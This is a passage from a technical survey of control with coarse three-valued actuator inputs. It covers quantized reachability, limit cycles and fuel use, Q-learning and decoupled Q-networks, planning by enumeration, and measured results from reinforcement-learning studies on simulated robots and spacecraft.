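where i and j are whole numbers. These states form a lattice, a regular grid of points. Each step changes j by u and i by 2j + u, so i and j are always both even or both odd. With h = 0.1, the velocity is a multiple of 0.1 and the position a multiple of 0.005. When the body is at rest, j is zero and i must be even, so it can stop only at multiples of 0.01. It can park at 0.02 or 0.03 but not at 0.025.

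*On the Reachability of Quantized Control Systems* (Bicchi, Marigo and Piccoli) gives a general result for discrete-time linear plants, x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k). If A and B have integer entries and the inputs are rational, every state reachable from the origin lies on a lattice. The double integrator meets this condition when its state is written in i and j instead of position and velocity. Adding levels at −0.5 and 0.5 would halve the spacing of its lattice, but the states between lattice points would remain unreachable.

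Other combinations of plants and inputs leave no gaps between reachable states. For a plant that simply adds its input, x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), the inputs 1 and −√2 can bring the state arbitrarily close to every point on the line, although this may take many steps. Bicchi and colleagues describe irrational inputs as a limiting case, because digital equipment stores rational numbers. For unstable plants, whether gaps remain can depend on number theory. If a single state variable is multiplied by the golden ratio, about 1.618, at every step, no finite set of rational inputs can bring it arbitrarily close to every value.

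The gaps come from the fixed control step. Bicchi and colleagues cite Raisch's result that, for continuous-time linear plants, a controller with quantised inputs can reach the same states as one with continuous inputs and the same limits if it can switch at any moment.

### A body that cannot stop

Suppose the double integrator is on level ground, with a control step of 0.1 seconds and a velocity of 0.03. The velocity can change only in jumps of 0.1, so it can take the values …, −0.17, −0.07, 0.03, 0.13, …, but never zero. No controller with these three inputs can stop the body, even with perfect state information.

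The slowest motion that stays in one place is a limit cycle in which the velocity alternates between 0.03 and −0.07. If the controller tolerates position errors inside a dead zone 0.2 wide, the body coasts forwards for about 6.7 seconds, and then one step of full reverse changes its velocity to −0.07. It coasts back for about 2.9 seconds, and one step of full forward restores the velocity to 0.03. Each firing uses 0.1 units of fuel, so the cycle uses 0.2 units in just under 10 seconds, or about 0.02 per second.

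More generally, if the body coasts at speed v in one direction and h − v in the other across a dead zone of width w, the fuel use per second is approximately

2·v·(h − v)/w

The worst case is v = h/2, where fuel use is h²/(2w), or 0.025 per second in this example. If v is zero, the body is at rest and uses no fuel.

A two-valued controller can never switch off, so it uses 1 unit of fuel per second whatever the velocity, about fifty times as much as the limit cycle with coasting. It can hold the position more tightly by reversing at almost every step, but a three-valued controller can do the same when precision matters and coast otherwise.

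Seyde and colleagues trained a two-valued controller that swung up a pole on a cart and balanced it. Because the controller had no zero or near-zero input, it kept incurring the input penalty while balancing. Continuous controllers trained on the same task used extreme inputs for the swing-up and inputs near zero for balancing.

The comparison changes when a steady force acts on the plant. Leomanni and colleagues derive the limit cycle that needs the fewest switches against a constant disturbance k, as a fraction of full input. The controller uses only zero and the extreme that opposes the disturbance. If the position may vary by a on either side of the target, one cycle takes

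4·√(a/(k(1 − k)))

seconds, and the thruster fires for a fraction k of that time. For the slope with k = 0.3 and a dead zone 0.2 wide, a is 0.1, so a cycle takes 2.8 seconds and includes 0.83 seconds of firing. The fuel use is 0.3 per second, the same as for a continuous actuator holding the body still. A wider dead zone does not save fuel here, but it does reduce wear: making it four times as wide halves the switching frequency.

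### Staying near the target

Control engineers usually require asymptotic stability, which means that a state starting near the target stays near it and converges to it. The body with velocity 0.03 cannot meet this requirement, but it can meet a weaker one called practical stability, in which the state enters a small region around the target and stays there. Bicchi and colleagues report that many studies of stabilisation with a finite set of inputs reach this conclusion.

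Convergence is still possible in special cases. If there are no disturbances and the body's state is on the same lattice as the target, the controller can bring the body exactly to rest, and zero input keeps it there. A vehicle with drag slows to rest when the input is zero.

The specification therefore has to include the size of the region. A 0.2-wide dead zone may be fine for a drifting platform but far too wide for a telescope.

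### Ways to shrink the oscillation

Shortening the control step reduces the smallest possible change in velocity. With h = 0.05, the body at velocity 0.03 can alternate between 0.03 and −0.02. Fuel use falls from about 0.02 to 0.006 per second, and the thruster fires less often because each crossing takes longer on average. But the controller must decide twice as often, and the actuator must deliver 0.05-second pulses, which the launcher's thrusters could not do. If the plant needs a constant partial input, faster switching also increases wear.

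Halving the actuator limit instead gives the same velocities and fuel use without a faster controller or shorter pulses. But large movements take longer. The four-unit move from rest to rest takes at least 5.7 seconds instead of 4. Braking distances also double, which shrinks the safe set, and the body cannot hold its position on a slope that pulls with more than 0.5.

Extra levels near zero keep the full strength available for emergencies. With additional inputs at −0.1 and 0.1, three steps of −0.1 stop the body from a velocity of 0.03. From 0.034, they leave a velocity of 0.004, so a much smaller limit cycle remains. Bicchi and colleagues describe the coarsest set of levels that makes a linear discrete-time plant truly converge. It contains zero and infinitely many positive and negative levels, each a fixed fraction of the one before, so they get closer together near zero. A finite set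 can only approximate this one, and every added level increases the number of joint actions. With five levels, three inputs have 125 joint actions instead of 27, and the robot with twelve motors has about 244 million.

Pulse-width modulation keeps the three force levels but varies how long the actuator fires within a control step. To stop the body from a velocity of 0.03, the controller applies full reverse force for 0.03 seconds and zero force for the other 0.07. Leomanni and colleagues list less thruster activity among its advantages over conventional bang-bang control. However, engineers have to tune the modulator by trial and error, and the method cannot directly enforce limits on the pointing error. In a simulation, Kienitz (2006) combines it with a dead zone to save fuel.

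With pulse-width modulation, the controller chooses a duration as well as a direction, so it has more than three actions. If a 0.1-second step allows durations in increments of 0.01 seconds, each input has 21 options: zero, and ten durations in each direction. The minimum on-time still limits how small a push can be. Alcorn, Schaub and Piggott explain in *Attitude Control Performance Analysis Using Discretized Thruster with Residual Tracking* (2016) that the commanded durations are also discrete.

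## Choosing and planning actions by enumeration

Extra levels and adjustable pulses give a controller more actions to compare at every control step. With one input and three levels, it can compare all three actions.

### Finding the largest Q-value

Suppose a tree stands in the middle of the road, and a Q-function assigns the values 8, 2 and 9 to steering left, going straight and steering right. A three-valued controller picks the argmax, the action with the largest Q-value, so it steers right.

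With continuous steering, the Q-values form a curve. The controller can look for the peak by sampling many inputs and keeping the best one, or it can use a second network, the actor, that learns to output a good input directly. The Q-network is then called the critic, and training moves the actor's output uphill on the critic's curve. If the actor steers slightly left, training moves it to the peak of 8 and never to the higher peak of 9. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) points out this weakness and removes the actor. Its network generates a set of candidate inputs, and the form of the Q-function makes the maximum easy to find from them. The method performs about as well as common deterministic actor-critic methods on Gymnasium's continuous tasks, but it needs a specially designed network.

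Enumeration always finds which of the three listed inputs has the highest learned value. That input can still be a bad choice if the learned values are wrong, and enumeration misses any peak at an unlisted input, such as 0.4.

### One update with three outputs

A deep Q-network (DQN) takes the state and returns one value per action. Training also needs the argmax, as one update on mountain car shows. The values below are made up and listed in the order reverse, zero, forward.

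1. In state s, the network returns −6.0, −5.2 and −3.5, so the controller applies forward. In a small fraction of steps it picks an action at random instead, to keep exploring.
2. The simulator returns a reward of −1 and the next state s′. The program stores this transition and later draws it from memory for training.
3. In s′, the network returns −5.0, −4.1 and −3.0, so the best next action is forward.
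4. An older copy of the network, the target network, gives −3.2 for that action. The program updates this copy only occasionally, which keeps the training target steady.
5. The target is y = −1 + 0.99·(−3.2) = −4.168. The factor 0.99 is the discount γ, which makes later rewards count slightly less.
6. The network had predicted −3.5 for forward in s, so the error is −0.668. A small change to the weights moves that output towards −4.168.

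The outputs for reverse and zero receive no error, so they change only because all three outputs share most of the network's weights. If s′ is the flag, the target is just −1.

In *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning*, Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2022) train on 256 transitions per update, so each update requires 256 maximisations over actions. A network with three outputs computes all 768 action values in one batch, whereas a critic over continuous actions needs 256 inner searches or 256 actor outputs.

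Steps 3 and 4 use different networks because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. If every action has a true value of 0 and each estimate has an independent standard normal error, the largest of three estimates averages 0.85 and the largest of eleven averages 1.59. Choosing an action with one network and evaluating it with another reduces this bias, and so does having fewer actions.

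### Looking several steps ahead

A controller with a model of the plant can also compare whole sequences of actions. It applies the first action of the best sequence, measures the new state and plans again. With one three-valued input, there are 3^H sequences of H steps, which is 59,049 for H = 10 and about 3.5 billion for H = 20. Sequences with the same beginning can share model calculations, so comparing all ten-step sequences takes 88,572 one-step calculations. At a million calculations per second, planning takes 0.09 seconds for ten steps and 87 minutes for twenty. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, twenty steps cover only 2 seconds, half the duration of the fastest four-unit move.

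For some plants, the planner can discard most sequences without losing the best one. The double integrator's states, for example, lie on a lattice, so many sequences end in the same state, and the planner needs to keep only the best sequence for each state. There are 681 distinct states after ten steps and only 5,361 after twenty. Most nonlinear plants rarely reach exactly the same state twice, and merging states that are only close introduces an error.

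Branch-and-bound does not depend on such coincidences. If a complete ten-step plan costs 12 and the first four steps of another already cost 13, the planner can skip all 729 ways of finishing the second plan, provided that no step has a negative cost. It still finds the best plan, but in the worst case it skips almost nothing. *Sphere decoding* is an efficient version for linear models. *On the SDP Relaxation of Direct Torque Finite Control Set Model Predictive Control* (2024) warns that stopping such a search early to save time can harm performance and even stability.

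Hardware limits can also remove sequences. In the motor drive of Stellato and colleagues, a switch may not jump directly between −1 and 1, because this could damage components. For one input that starts at zero, this rule cuts the number of ten-step sequences from 59,049 to 8,119.

A planner can also hold each action for several steps. If a 20-step plan changes its input only every four steps, 243 sequences remain. The plan then has the timing errors of a control step four times as long, although replanning at every step corrects some of them. Limiting the number of switches instead keeps the finer timing. There are 2,169 sequences of 20 steps with at most two switches, and the minimum-fuel move of the double integrator needs no more than two. This limit does not suit a vehicle that has to switch constantly to hold a partial throttle.

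A planner can also look only a short way ahead and use a value function to account for later steps. Stellato and colleagues' inverter has three inputs, each with three possible values, so there are 27^N sequences over N steps, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for N = 10. They computed an approximate value function in advance and added it to the objective at the end of each short plan. At the same switching frequency, one-step planning gave a current distortion of 5.24%, slightly better than the 5.29% of an earlier controller that planned ten steps ahead without the value function. The two controllers also penalise switching differently, so the value function may not explain the whole gain. Planning ten steps ahead with the value function reduced the distortion to 4.80%. On a small programmable chip, the one-step version took 5.76 microseconds, well within the 25-microsecond control step.

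Monte Carlo tree search simulates a limited number of sequences, mostly along branches that have scored well so far, so it is not guaranteed to find the best one. *Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a robot that pushes objects across a table. The search has eight branches per state, each a short movement learned from 16-step windows of human demonstrations. At a depth of five there are 32,768 sequences, and the search runs 4,096 simulations per decision. With obstacles that were absent from the demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 78% to 97% of simulated trials, depending on the object. When the researchers chose the eight branches by how well they reproduced the demonstrated commands, instead of the resulting motion, success fell to between 47% and 59%.

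Sun and colleagues also prove a bound on the value lost by using a finite action set:

loss ≤ (L_r + γ·L_V)/(1 − γ) · B

B is the largest distance, over all states, between a next state that the full range can reach and the nearest one that the finite set can reach. L_r and L_V measure how steeply the reward and the value change with the next state. For the double integrator with three levels, the worst case is an input of one half, which produces a velocity h/2 away from the nearest available one. A shorter control step reduces B, but if the discount per second stays the same, 1 − γ shrinks in proportion, so the bound hardly improves. The bound can also be far too pessimistic for fast three-valued control, because it compares single steps and ignores the averaging that fast switching achieves over many steps.

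### Many inputs at once

Splitting the list by input would leave far fewer numbers to compare than the 3^m joint actions, as these simulated tasks show.

| Plant | Inputs m | Joint actions 3^m | Values per input, 3m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Spacecraft | 3 | 27 | 9 |
| Cheetah | 6 | 729 | 18 |
| Quadruped | 12 | 531,441 | 36 |
| Humanoid | 21 | 10.5 billion | 63 |
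| Dog | 38 | 1.35 × 10¹⁸ | 114 |

For the quadruped, a DQN with one output per joint action and 500 units in its last hidden layer would need about 266 million weights in the output layer. Seyde and colleagues found that an ordinary three-level DQN ran out of memory on their high-dimensional tasks.

One way to shorten the list is to let only one joint act at a time. *StaQ* (2025) describes this option, which leaves 2m + 1 actions including zero, or 77 for the dog. A legged robot that must support its weight with several joints at once would then have to switch rapidly between them, so each would get full torque only part of the time.

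### Decoupled Q-Networks

Seyde and colleagues keep every joint action available but split the Q-function into one part per input. In their Decoupled Q-Network (DecQN), the value of a joint action is an average:

Q(s, u) = (1/m)·[Q₁(s, u₁) + Q₂(s, u₂) + … + Q_m(s, u_m)]

Each part depends on the whole state but on only one input. Changing u₁ affects only the first part, so the best joint action consists of the best level for each input separately. For the dog, the controller compares three numbers 38 times. The training target splits in the same way:

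y = r + (γ/m)·[max Q₁(s′, ·) + … + max Q_m(s′, ·)]

All parts share one network up to the output layer, and training uses a single error for their average. When the researchers gave each input its own error instead, performance dropped, especially on tasks with many inputs.

There is a reason to expect this split to work on control-affine plants. Over a short control step, the next state is approximately

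s + h·(f(s) + g₁(s)·u₁ + … + g_m(s)·u_m)

To first order in h, the change in value is a sum with one term per input, as in the maximum principle. Interactions between inputs appear only in terms proportional to h². This first-order approximation is least accurate where the value changes abruptly, such as at a collision. Seyde and colleagues make a related argument for rewards that are roughly linear in the next state, and call their assumptions strong.

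The experiments compared DecQN, with three levels per input, to D4PG and DMPO, two actor-critic methods with continuous actions, on simulated walking, balancing and manipulation tasks. Each result averages ten training runs, and DecQN used the same settings on every task. DecQN was competitive with both methods and sometimes better, including on the humanoid and dog tasks. A version with 21 levels did about as well on the tasks where it was tried. QT-Opt and AQL, which search a continuous or large action space by sampling, kept up on tasks with few inputs but fell behind quickly as the number of inputs grew. Soft actor-critic, another continuous method, did better on the humanoid but failed to learn the dog task.

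With camera images as input, DecQN used only two levels. It again came close to strong continuous methods on several tasks but lost some performance on the humanoid.

A later rerun of three-level DecQN in *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (Nooranbakht, Basiri Azad and Bödecker, 2026) gave very different results. Without tuning, DecQN scored 9 out of 1,000 on a two-joint reaching task. A two-valued actor-critic controller scored 943 on the same task, so coarse actions cannot explain the failure. The more likely causes are the implementation or the training settings, including one network update for every eight simulation steps. The researchers did not investigate further, but the result shows that DecQN's performance can depend heavily on details outside the action set.

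### Coordination that the split cannot represent

Suppose a tracked vehicle has a wall in front and a drop behind. Turning on the spot in either direction is worth 10, while driving both tracks forward or both in reverse is worth −10. The values of the two turns add up to 20, and those of the two straight moves to −20. A split Q-function, which adds a value for the left track to a value for the right, must make these two sums equal because both contain the same four numbers, one for forward and one for reverse on each track. If the training data contain all four combinations equally often, the best fit gives each combination a value of zero, so the controller ranks a turn no higher than reversing off the edge. A Q-function with one output per joint action can represent all four values correctly.

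Training does not usually sample all combinations equally. If the left track mostly drives forward, reverse starts to appear better for the right track, and the two inputs settle on one turning direction. The state can also help because it includes the vehicle's turning rate, so once a turn has started, both tracks can continue it in the same direction.

Seyde and colleagues saw both effects in small two-input games. In one game, matching inputs earned a reward and opposite inputs earned a penalty. When the penalty was large, DecQN could not reliably solve the single-step version, but it succeeded when the inputs accelerated a moving point over many steps and the network received the point's velocity. In another game, DecQN often settled on the second-best pair of actions because changing either input in the best pair led to a poor reward. Giving more weight to better-than-expected outcomes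 solved this, but it can slow learning in tasks that need wide exploration.

Another solution is to choose the inputs in sequence. An autoregressive controller might choose the left track's input first and then use it to choose the right track's. This can represent the turn, but a controller for 38 joints must make 38 decisions in a row.

*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (Flavin and Sen, 2026) compared these approaches across three families of learning algorithms, in 220 configurations with five runs each. Only the lunar lander task had three levels on every input. Most inputs in the other tasks had 9 to 11 options, and one had 100. Autoregressive choice performed best overall but required more computation. Additive splits like DecQN's gave the best balance of performance and computation, and Flavin and Sen recommend them as the default. Choosing among all joint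 actions at once performed worse, probably because most tasks had between 300 and 6,000 of them. That result is weak evidence about a three-level plant with two or three inputs, where a full list has only 9 or 27 entries and represents every interaction between inputs.

They also tested a more flexible split, which combines the parts through a network whose total never falls when one part rises. It did worse as the number of options grew. It would not solve the tracked vehicle's problem either, because each track's best input still cannot depend on what the other track does.

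### Planning with binned actions

Splitting the choice by input also makes lookahead possible for robots with many joints. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) divides each joint's range into 31 bins, far more than three. For a robot with 38 joints, that gives about 5 × 10⁵⁶ joint actions but only 1,178 bin probabilities. At each decision, the planner does the following:

1. A network assigns a probability to each bin of each joint.
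2. The planner draws eight different bins per joint, using random noise to favour likely ones, and combines them into eight joint actions.
3. A tree search with a learned model compares these actions in 16 simulations.
4. The planner raises the probabilities of the winning bins and their neighbours, keeps the winner, draws seven new joint actions and searches once more.

The search scores each joint action as a whole, so it can select a good combination that the separate probabilities do not represent. But it can only choose from the eight combinations it draws, and these may all be poor if a task needs many joints to match precisely.

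In the simulated dog running task, the planner scored 613 out of 1,000, compared with 406 for the system it was built on, which draws continuous actions from a bell curve. Part of that gain could come from the second round of search, but on three humanoid tasks, the binned version still scored 139 to 150 points higher than a bell-curve version with two rounds and the same search budget.

The researchers tried 11, 21, 31 and 41 bins on 14 harder humanoid tasks, with three runs per setting. The average normalised scores were 0.62, 0.66, 0.74 and 0.69. These results do not show how three levels would perform, partly because the planner uses the centre of each bin. With 11 bins the strongest input is 0.91, and with three it would be 0.67. Using fewer bins therefore weakens the strongest inputs as well as making the levels coarser, whereas a three-valued set keeps the full-strength inputs.

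Each decision took about 247 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for a controller that only evaluates an actor network. A robot that chooses a new input 40 to 100 times per second has 10 to 25 milliseconds per decision. A simulation can pause while the planner runs, but on hardware the search would have to run at least ten times faster.

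## Measured performance of learned controllers with coarse actions

Several groups have trained the same kind of controller once with coarse actions and once with continuous ones, and compared the results. Most report the return, the total reward over an episode. The return reflects fuel use or jerky motion only if the reward penalizes them. A coarse controller can therefore match a continuous one on return and still burn more fuel, wear out its valves sooner or stop less precisely.

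### Simulated robots at full strength

The usual policy for continuous control in 2021 was Gaussian. For each control input, the network outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, and the controller draws the input's value from that curve. Seyde and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a weighted random choice between full reverse and full forward and left the rest of the learning algorithm unchanged.

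The experiments used four algorithms. PPO learns only from its most recent experience, SAC and MPO also reuse older experience, and DreamerV2 learns a model of the robot from camera images and trains the controller in that model. The tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots, and each result is the average of four training runs.

The two-valued controllers generally earned about the same return as the Gaussian ones. They did worse with SAC on the cart-pole tasks, where training tended to converge too early, and with DreamerV2 on a task in which a finger spins an object. The Gaussian version of DreamerV2 also had some trouble with that task, and it may be harder to learn a model from extreme inputs alone.

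The trained Gaussian controllers also applied mostly extreme inputs on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks, although they could apply any value in between. The pattern on the humanoid varied across joints and training runs.

Two controllers can earn equal returns even if extreme inputs are worse than intermediate ones. Large random pushes help a controller explore more of the task, so a two-valued controller could discover better behaviour during training and then lose part of the gain through its coarse inputs. Seyde and colleagues separated the two effects with an imitation test in which a trained Gaussian controller served as the teacher. The student controlled the robot and learned to copy the action the teacher would have taken in each state. For the two-valued student, the researchers first converted the teacher's actions to the extremes.

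A student that copies a teacher does not have to find good behaviour itself, so exploration matters much less. The two-valued students did about as well as Gaussian students on every task except the humanoid. On those tasks, the robot apparently needed little more than the direction of each push.

### Disturbances and slower control

Full-strength inputs may overshoot when sensor readings are late or wrong. Seyde and colleagues tested this by training controllers on robots with altered masses, limb shapes, friction or damping. The two types of controller again performed comparably.

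The researchers also disturbed the sensors of controllers trained under ideal conditions. In separate tests, readings froze or dropped to zero for five timesteps at a time, arrived six timesteps late, or contained random noise. In another test, they reduced the control frequency to a tenth of its normal value for the cart-pole, a fifth for the walker and a quarter for the quadruped.

Two-valued and Gaussian controllers lost similar amounts relative to their own undisturbed scores. The researchers suggest that the robots' inertia smooths the abrupt inputs. However, the Gaussian controllers also used many extreme inputs, so the test compares two fairly similar styles of control. It is weaker evidence of how either would compare with a controller designed to be gentle.

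### Action costs and the three-valued runs

The results change when the reward includes a penalty for using the actuators, which a two-valued controller incurs continually, even while it balances a pole. In a smaller set of runs with MPO, Seyde and colleagues found that two-valued, three-valued and Gaussian controllers performed similarly on most tasks, and that the three-valued one avoided this continual penalty on the cart-pole. However, it learned more slowly than the two-valued one on some tasks, such as the walker.

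Adding zero to the action set slows learning because a controller that often applies no input explores less. Random inputs have a root-mean-square size of 1 if they are chosen from −1 and 1, 0.82 if they are chosen from −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and 0.58 if they are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A body that starts at rest and receives random pushes therefore typically travels 18% less far with three values than with two.

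The effect is much larger when rewards are sparse, meaning that the controller earns nothing until it already does the task fairly well. Seyde and colleagues compared the three action sets on a cart-pole, a walker and a quadruped, each in three versions:

| Version of the task | Two-valued | Three-valued | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | Learns | Learns | Learns |
| Sparse reward (cart-pole and walker) | Learns fastest | Learns | Learns |
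| Sparse reward with an action cost | Learns, but keeps paying the cost | Fails | Fails |

In the last version, the three-valued and Gaussian controllers ended with a return of zero. They learned that staying still avoids the penalty, and stopped moving before they ever reached a reward. The two-valued controller cannot stay still, so it receives the same penalty of 0.5 per step whatever it does, and the penalty cannot influence its choices. Over an episode of 1,000 steps the penalty totals 500 points, on tasks where the maximum reward is 1,000.

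The best final controller and the easiest one to learn also differed in a pendulum task. Under an absolute-value cost, a three-valued controller can represent the best solution exactly, but the Gaussian controller learned much faster.

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (2025) gives some further evidence on very small action sets, using the task of balancing a pole on a cart. A selection method picks between 3 and 20 of the 501 available forces in advance. Over 30 repetitions, the selected sets achieved most of the full set's performance, and their results varied less. However, the method can pick any three forces, so this does not test the specific set of full reverse, zero and full forward.

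### Inspecting a spacecraft

Hamilton and colleagues made the most direct comparison of three thrust levels with finer levels and continuous thrust. They simulated a spacecraft with two tasks near a passive spacecraft. They trained controllers with PPO for 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 21, 31, 41, 51 and 101 thrust levels per axis and for continuous thrust, with thrust limits of 1 and 0.1 newtons. For each setting, they did ten training runs of 5 million steps each and tested each finished controller in 100 episodes.

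The published figures are interquartile means, which average the results for each measure after discarding the lowest and highest quarters. This makes success figures look more extreme than the plain success rate. A figure of 0 means that at most 25% of episodes succeeded, and a figure of 1 means that at least 75% did. A figure of 0.46 corresponds to a success rate of 48%.

In the inspection task, the spacecraft flies around its target until it has seen all 99 points on the surface in sunlight. It selects a new thrust every 10 seconds. The test reward is 0.1 for each new point, minus 0.1 for each metre per second of fuel and minus 1 for a collision. Fuel is measured as the total change of speed that the thrusters deliver, summed over the three axes.

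| Limit and levels | Points seen | Success | Fuel (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 N, continuous | 99.0 | 1.00 | 10.8 | 8.73 |
| 0.1 N, 3 levels | 96.7 | 0.46 | 5.2 | 8.98 |
| 0.1 N, 5 levels | 95.0 | 0.23 | 7.2 | 8.68 |
| 0.1 N, 101 levels | 89.1 | 0.00 | 5.8 | 8.32 |
| 1 N, continuous | 95.8 | 0.45 | 13.0 | 7.82 |
| 1 N, 3 levels | 96.4 | 0.47 | 7.2 | 8.74 |
| 1 N, 5 levels | 98.3 | 0.63 | 6.2 | 9.06 |
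| 1 N, 21 levels | 94.0 | 0.38 | 4.8 | 8.82 |
| 1 N, 101 levels | 90.2 | 0.18 | 15.2 | 7.09 |

Hamilton and colleagues name three thrust levels with a limit of 0.1 newtons as the best setting for inspection. Of the settings with that limit, it has the highest reward and the lowest fuel use. Compared with continuous thrust, it inspects about two fewer points on the surface but saves 5.6 metres per second of fuel. Its reward is higher because one point counts as much as one metre per second of fuel in the reward. An operator who needs every point inspected would choose continuous thrust.

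Three levels save fuel partly because they make coasting easy. The three-level controller's fuel use corresponds to about 62 single-axis firings in an episode with roughly 1,000 opportunities to fire. A continuous controller almost never outputs exactly zero, so it uses a little fuel at nearly every step. The continuous controller's average thrust per axis was about 13% of the limit, twice as much as with three levels.

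Easy coasting cannot fully explain the saving, because at 0.1 newtons the controllers with 101 levels also used only 5.8 metres per second. Those controllers observed ten fewer points than the continuous ones, which may account for some of their saving.

The size of the smallest push also matters. One firing at 1 newton changes the spacecraft's speed by almost three times the maximum starting speed of an episode. With three levels, the spacecraft jerked back and forth while correcting its path. At 0.1 newtons the path was much smoother, and inspection from a distance needs no finer corrections. Among the settings with a 1-newton limit, fuel use was lowest with 21 levels, the smallest set that includes a 0.1-newton push.

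Controllers with five thrust levels at 1 newton earned the highest reward in the experiment. They also inspected more points and had a higher success figure than controllers with three levels at 0.1 newtons, but used about one metre per second more fuel. The difference in reward is small compared with the spread between episodes, so the experiment is stronger evidence for using coarse thrust in inspection than for using exactly three levels.

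### Docking

In the docking task, the spacecraft starts 100 to 150 metres from its target and has 2,000 seconds to come within 10 metres of it at no more than 0.2 metres per second. It selects a new thrust every second. Hamilton and colleagues also tried two uneven action sets for this task, which combine full thrust with much weaker levels.

| Limit and levels | Success | Fuel (m/s) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
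| 0.1 N, continuous | 0.84 | 11.6 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 N, 3 levels | 0.00 | 15.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.1 N, 5 levels | 1.00 | 77.1 | 2.03 |
| 0.1 N, 101 levels | 0.72 | 99.0 | 1.66 |
| 1 N, continuous | 0.57 | 13.2 | 1.41 |
| 1 N, 3 levels | 0.00 | 9.6 | 0.69 |
| 1 N, 5 levels | 0.00 | 9.6 | 0.63 |
| 1 N, 101 levels | 1.00 | 293.4 | 2.15 |
| 0, ±0.1 and ±1 N | 1.00 | 90.1 | 2.03 |
| 0, ±0.001, ±0.01, ±0.1 and ±1 N | 1.00 | 43.0 | 1.93 |

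Hamilton and colleagues judge continuous thrust at 0.1 newtons to be the best setting because it combines a high success figure with low fuel use. Several discrete settings docked more often and earned more reward, but they used at least 3.7 times as much fuel. The researchers attribute this to the precise adjustments that docking requires on the final approach. Continuous controllers make these adjustments with thrusts close to zero, while discrete controllers keep switching between levels. The results for the uneven sets fit this explanation, since the set with the very weak levels used less than half as much fuel as the set without them.

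At 1 newton, 101 levels approximate any thrust to within 0.01 newtons, yet this setting used 22 times as much fuel as continuous thrust, so resolution alone cannot explain the gap. The training method is a more likely cause, because a Gaussian policy can reduce its thrust by moving one bell curve towards zero, while a policy over 101 separate levels has to learn a probability for each level.

The failure with three levels also looks more like a training problem than a hardware limit. At 0.1 newtons, one firing changes the speed by only 0.008 metres per second, a small fraction of the permitted docking speed. Typical three-level episodes timed out rather than ending in a crash, with the spacecraft drifting at about 0.03 metres per second. A planner could probably dock with the same three thrusts by starting a slow approach, coasting and making a few corrections.

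Some of the docking figures do not fit the stated set-up. A spacecraft that fired at 0.1 newtons on all three axes for the full 2,000 seconds would use 50 metres per second, but the table lists values of 77 and 99 at that thrust limit. The rewards are also higher than the stated formula allows, since its time penalty alone would subtract almost 9 points from an 886-second docking. If all the fuel figures share the same scaling error, their ranking still holds. The absolute amounts and the docking rewards are less trustworthy.

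### Starting coarse and adding levels

Coarse actions help at the start of training, when the controller has to find rewards, and finer actions help at the end, when it has to save effort. *Growing Q-Networks* (Seyde, Werner and colleagues, 2024) therefore moves from coarse to finer actions during training. The method builds on Decoupled Q-Networks, which keep a separate list of action values for each input.

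The network has nine outputs per control input from the start, but the controller may use only the two extremes at first, then three levels, then five, then all nine. The maximum in the training target is restricted to the same levels, so the values of locked levels cannot distort learning. Because all outputs share most of the network's weights, a newly unlocked level starts with a sensible value instead of a random one.

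One version of the method adds levels on a fixed schedule. The other waits until progress stalls. It computes a threshold from the moving average and standard deviation of recent returns, which for positive returns is

0.95 × average + 0.9 × standard deviation

and adds levels when the current return is below it. For example, with an average of 400 and a standard deviation of 50, the threshold is 425. A controller that is still improving quickly scores above 425 and keeps its coarse actions. If it has not yet found any reward, the average, the deviation and the threshold are all zero. The return is then not below the threshold, so the controller goes on exploring with full-strength inputs.

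Tests of the growing controllers used Control Suite tasks with up to 38 inputs and subtracted 0.1 or 0.5 times the squared inputs from the reward. The growing controllers ended with higher returns than controllers fixed at two levels and explored better than controllers fixed at nine. They were competitive with the continuous methods D4PG and DMPO, and clearly better on some humanoid tasks. Adding levels when progress stalled generally worked better than adding them on a fixed schedule.

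Adding action levels during training thus recovers most of the performance that two-valued control loses under an action penalty. The experiment does not show how much of this recovery comes from adding zero and how much from the finer levels, because three levels were only a stage in training. Nooranbakht and colleagues propose a more selective version that adds levels only where the Q-function indicates that finer choices would be useful.

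Coarse inputs worked less well on a simulated robot arm whose inputs set velocities instead of forces. Inertia does not smooth velocity commands, so every switch between levels shows directly in the motion. With a control step of 0.1 seconds, a full-strength force moves a resting body of unit mass by 0.005 units in one step, while a full-strength velocity command moves it by 0.1 units. Controllers that started with two levels performed well only after they gained finer ones. Controllers that started with nine levels and grew to 65 did better than those fixed at nine and were competitive with D4PG on average.

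### Categorical actors with fine bins

By 2026, much of the research on discrete actions had moved to far finer sets. In *RN-D*, Bian, Feng and colleagues (2026) replaced the Gaussian policy in PPO with a categorical one, which assigns a probability to each of 41 evenly spaced levels of each control input, including both extremes and zero. They also used a more stable network design, and tested the combination on 5 simulated walking tasks and 15 simulated manipulation tasks. It scored highest overall and matched the best alternative with 1.3 to 1.9 times fewer simulation steps.

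The benefit came mainly from the way a categorical policy learns. In one test, the network still computed probabilities for the 41 levels, but it used the levels' weighted average as the mean of a Gaussian and was trained like a Gaussian policy, and most of the improvement disappeared.

Part of the explanation is noise in the training signal. In a simplified case where every action earns the same return R, the noise in the gradient for one input has an expected squared size of

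- R²/σ² for a Gaussian policy with standard deviation σ
- at most R²·(1 − 1/K) for a categorical policy with K levels

As a Gaussian policy becomes more certain, σ shrinks and its gradient noise grows, reaching 100·R² at σ = 0.1. The limit for a categorical policy is 0.67·R² with three levels and 0.98·R² with 41. The Gaussian and categorical expressions refer to different network outputs, so their ratio is not an exact measure of how much less noisy the categorical policy is. However, the gradient noise measured during training was also much lower for the categorical policy.

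This argument applies to three levels as well as to 41, so a three-valued policy may share the training advantage. The experiments do not test this, since they cover only 11 to 1,001 levels. Within that range, adding levels often made results worse. On a cube-stacking task, success dropped sharply beyond about 100 levels. Training on a humanoid with 17 inputs took 0.76 hours with 11 levels, 1.74 hours with 41, and just under 2 hours with 61 or more.

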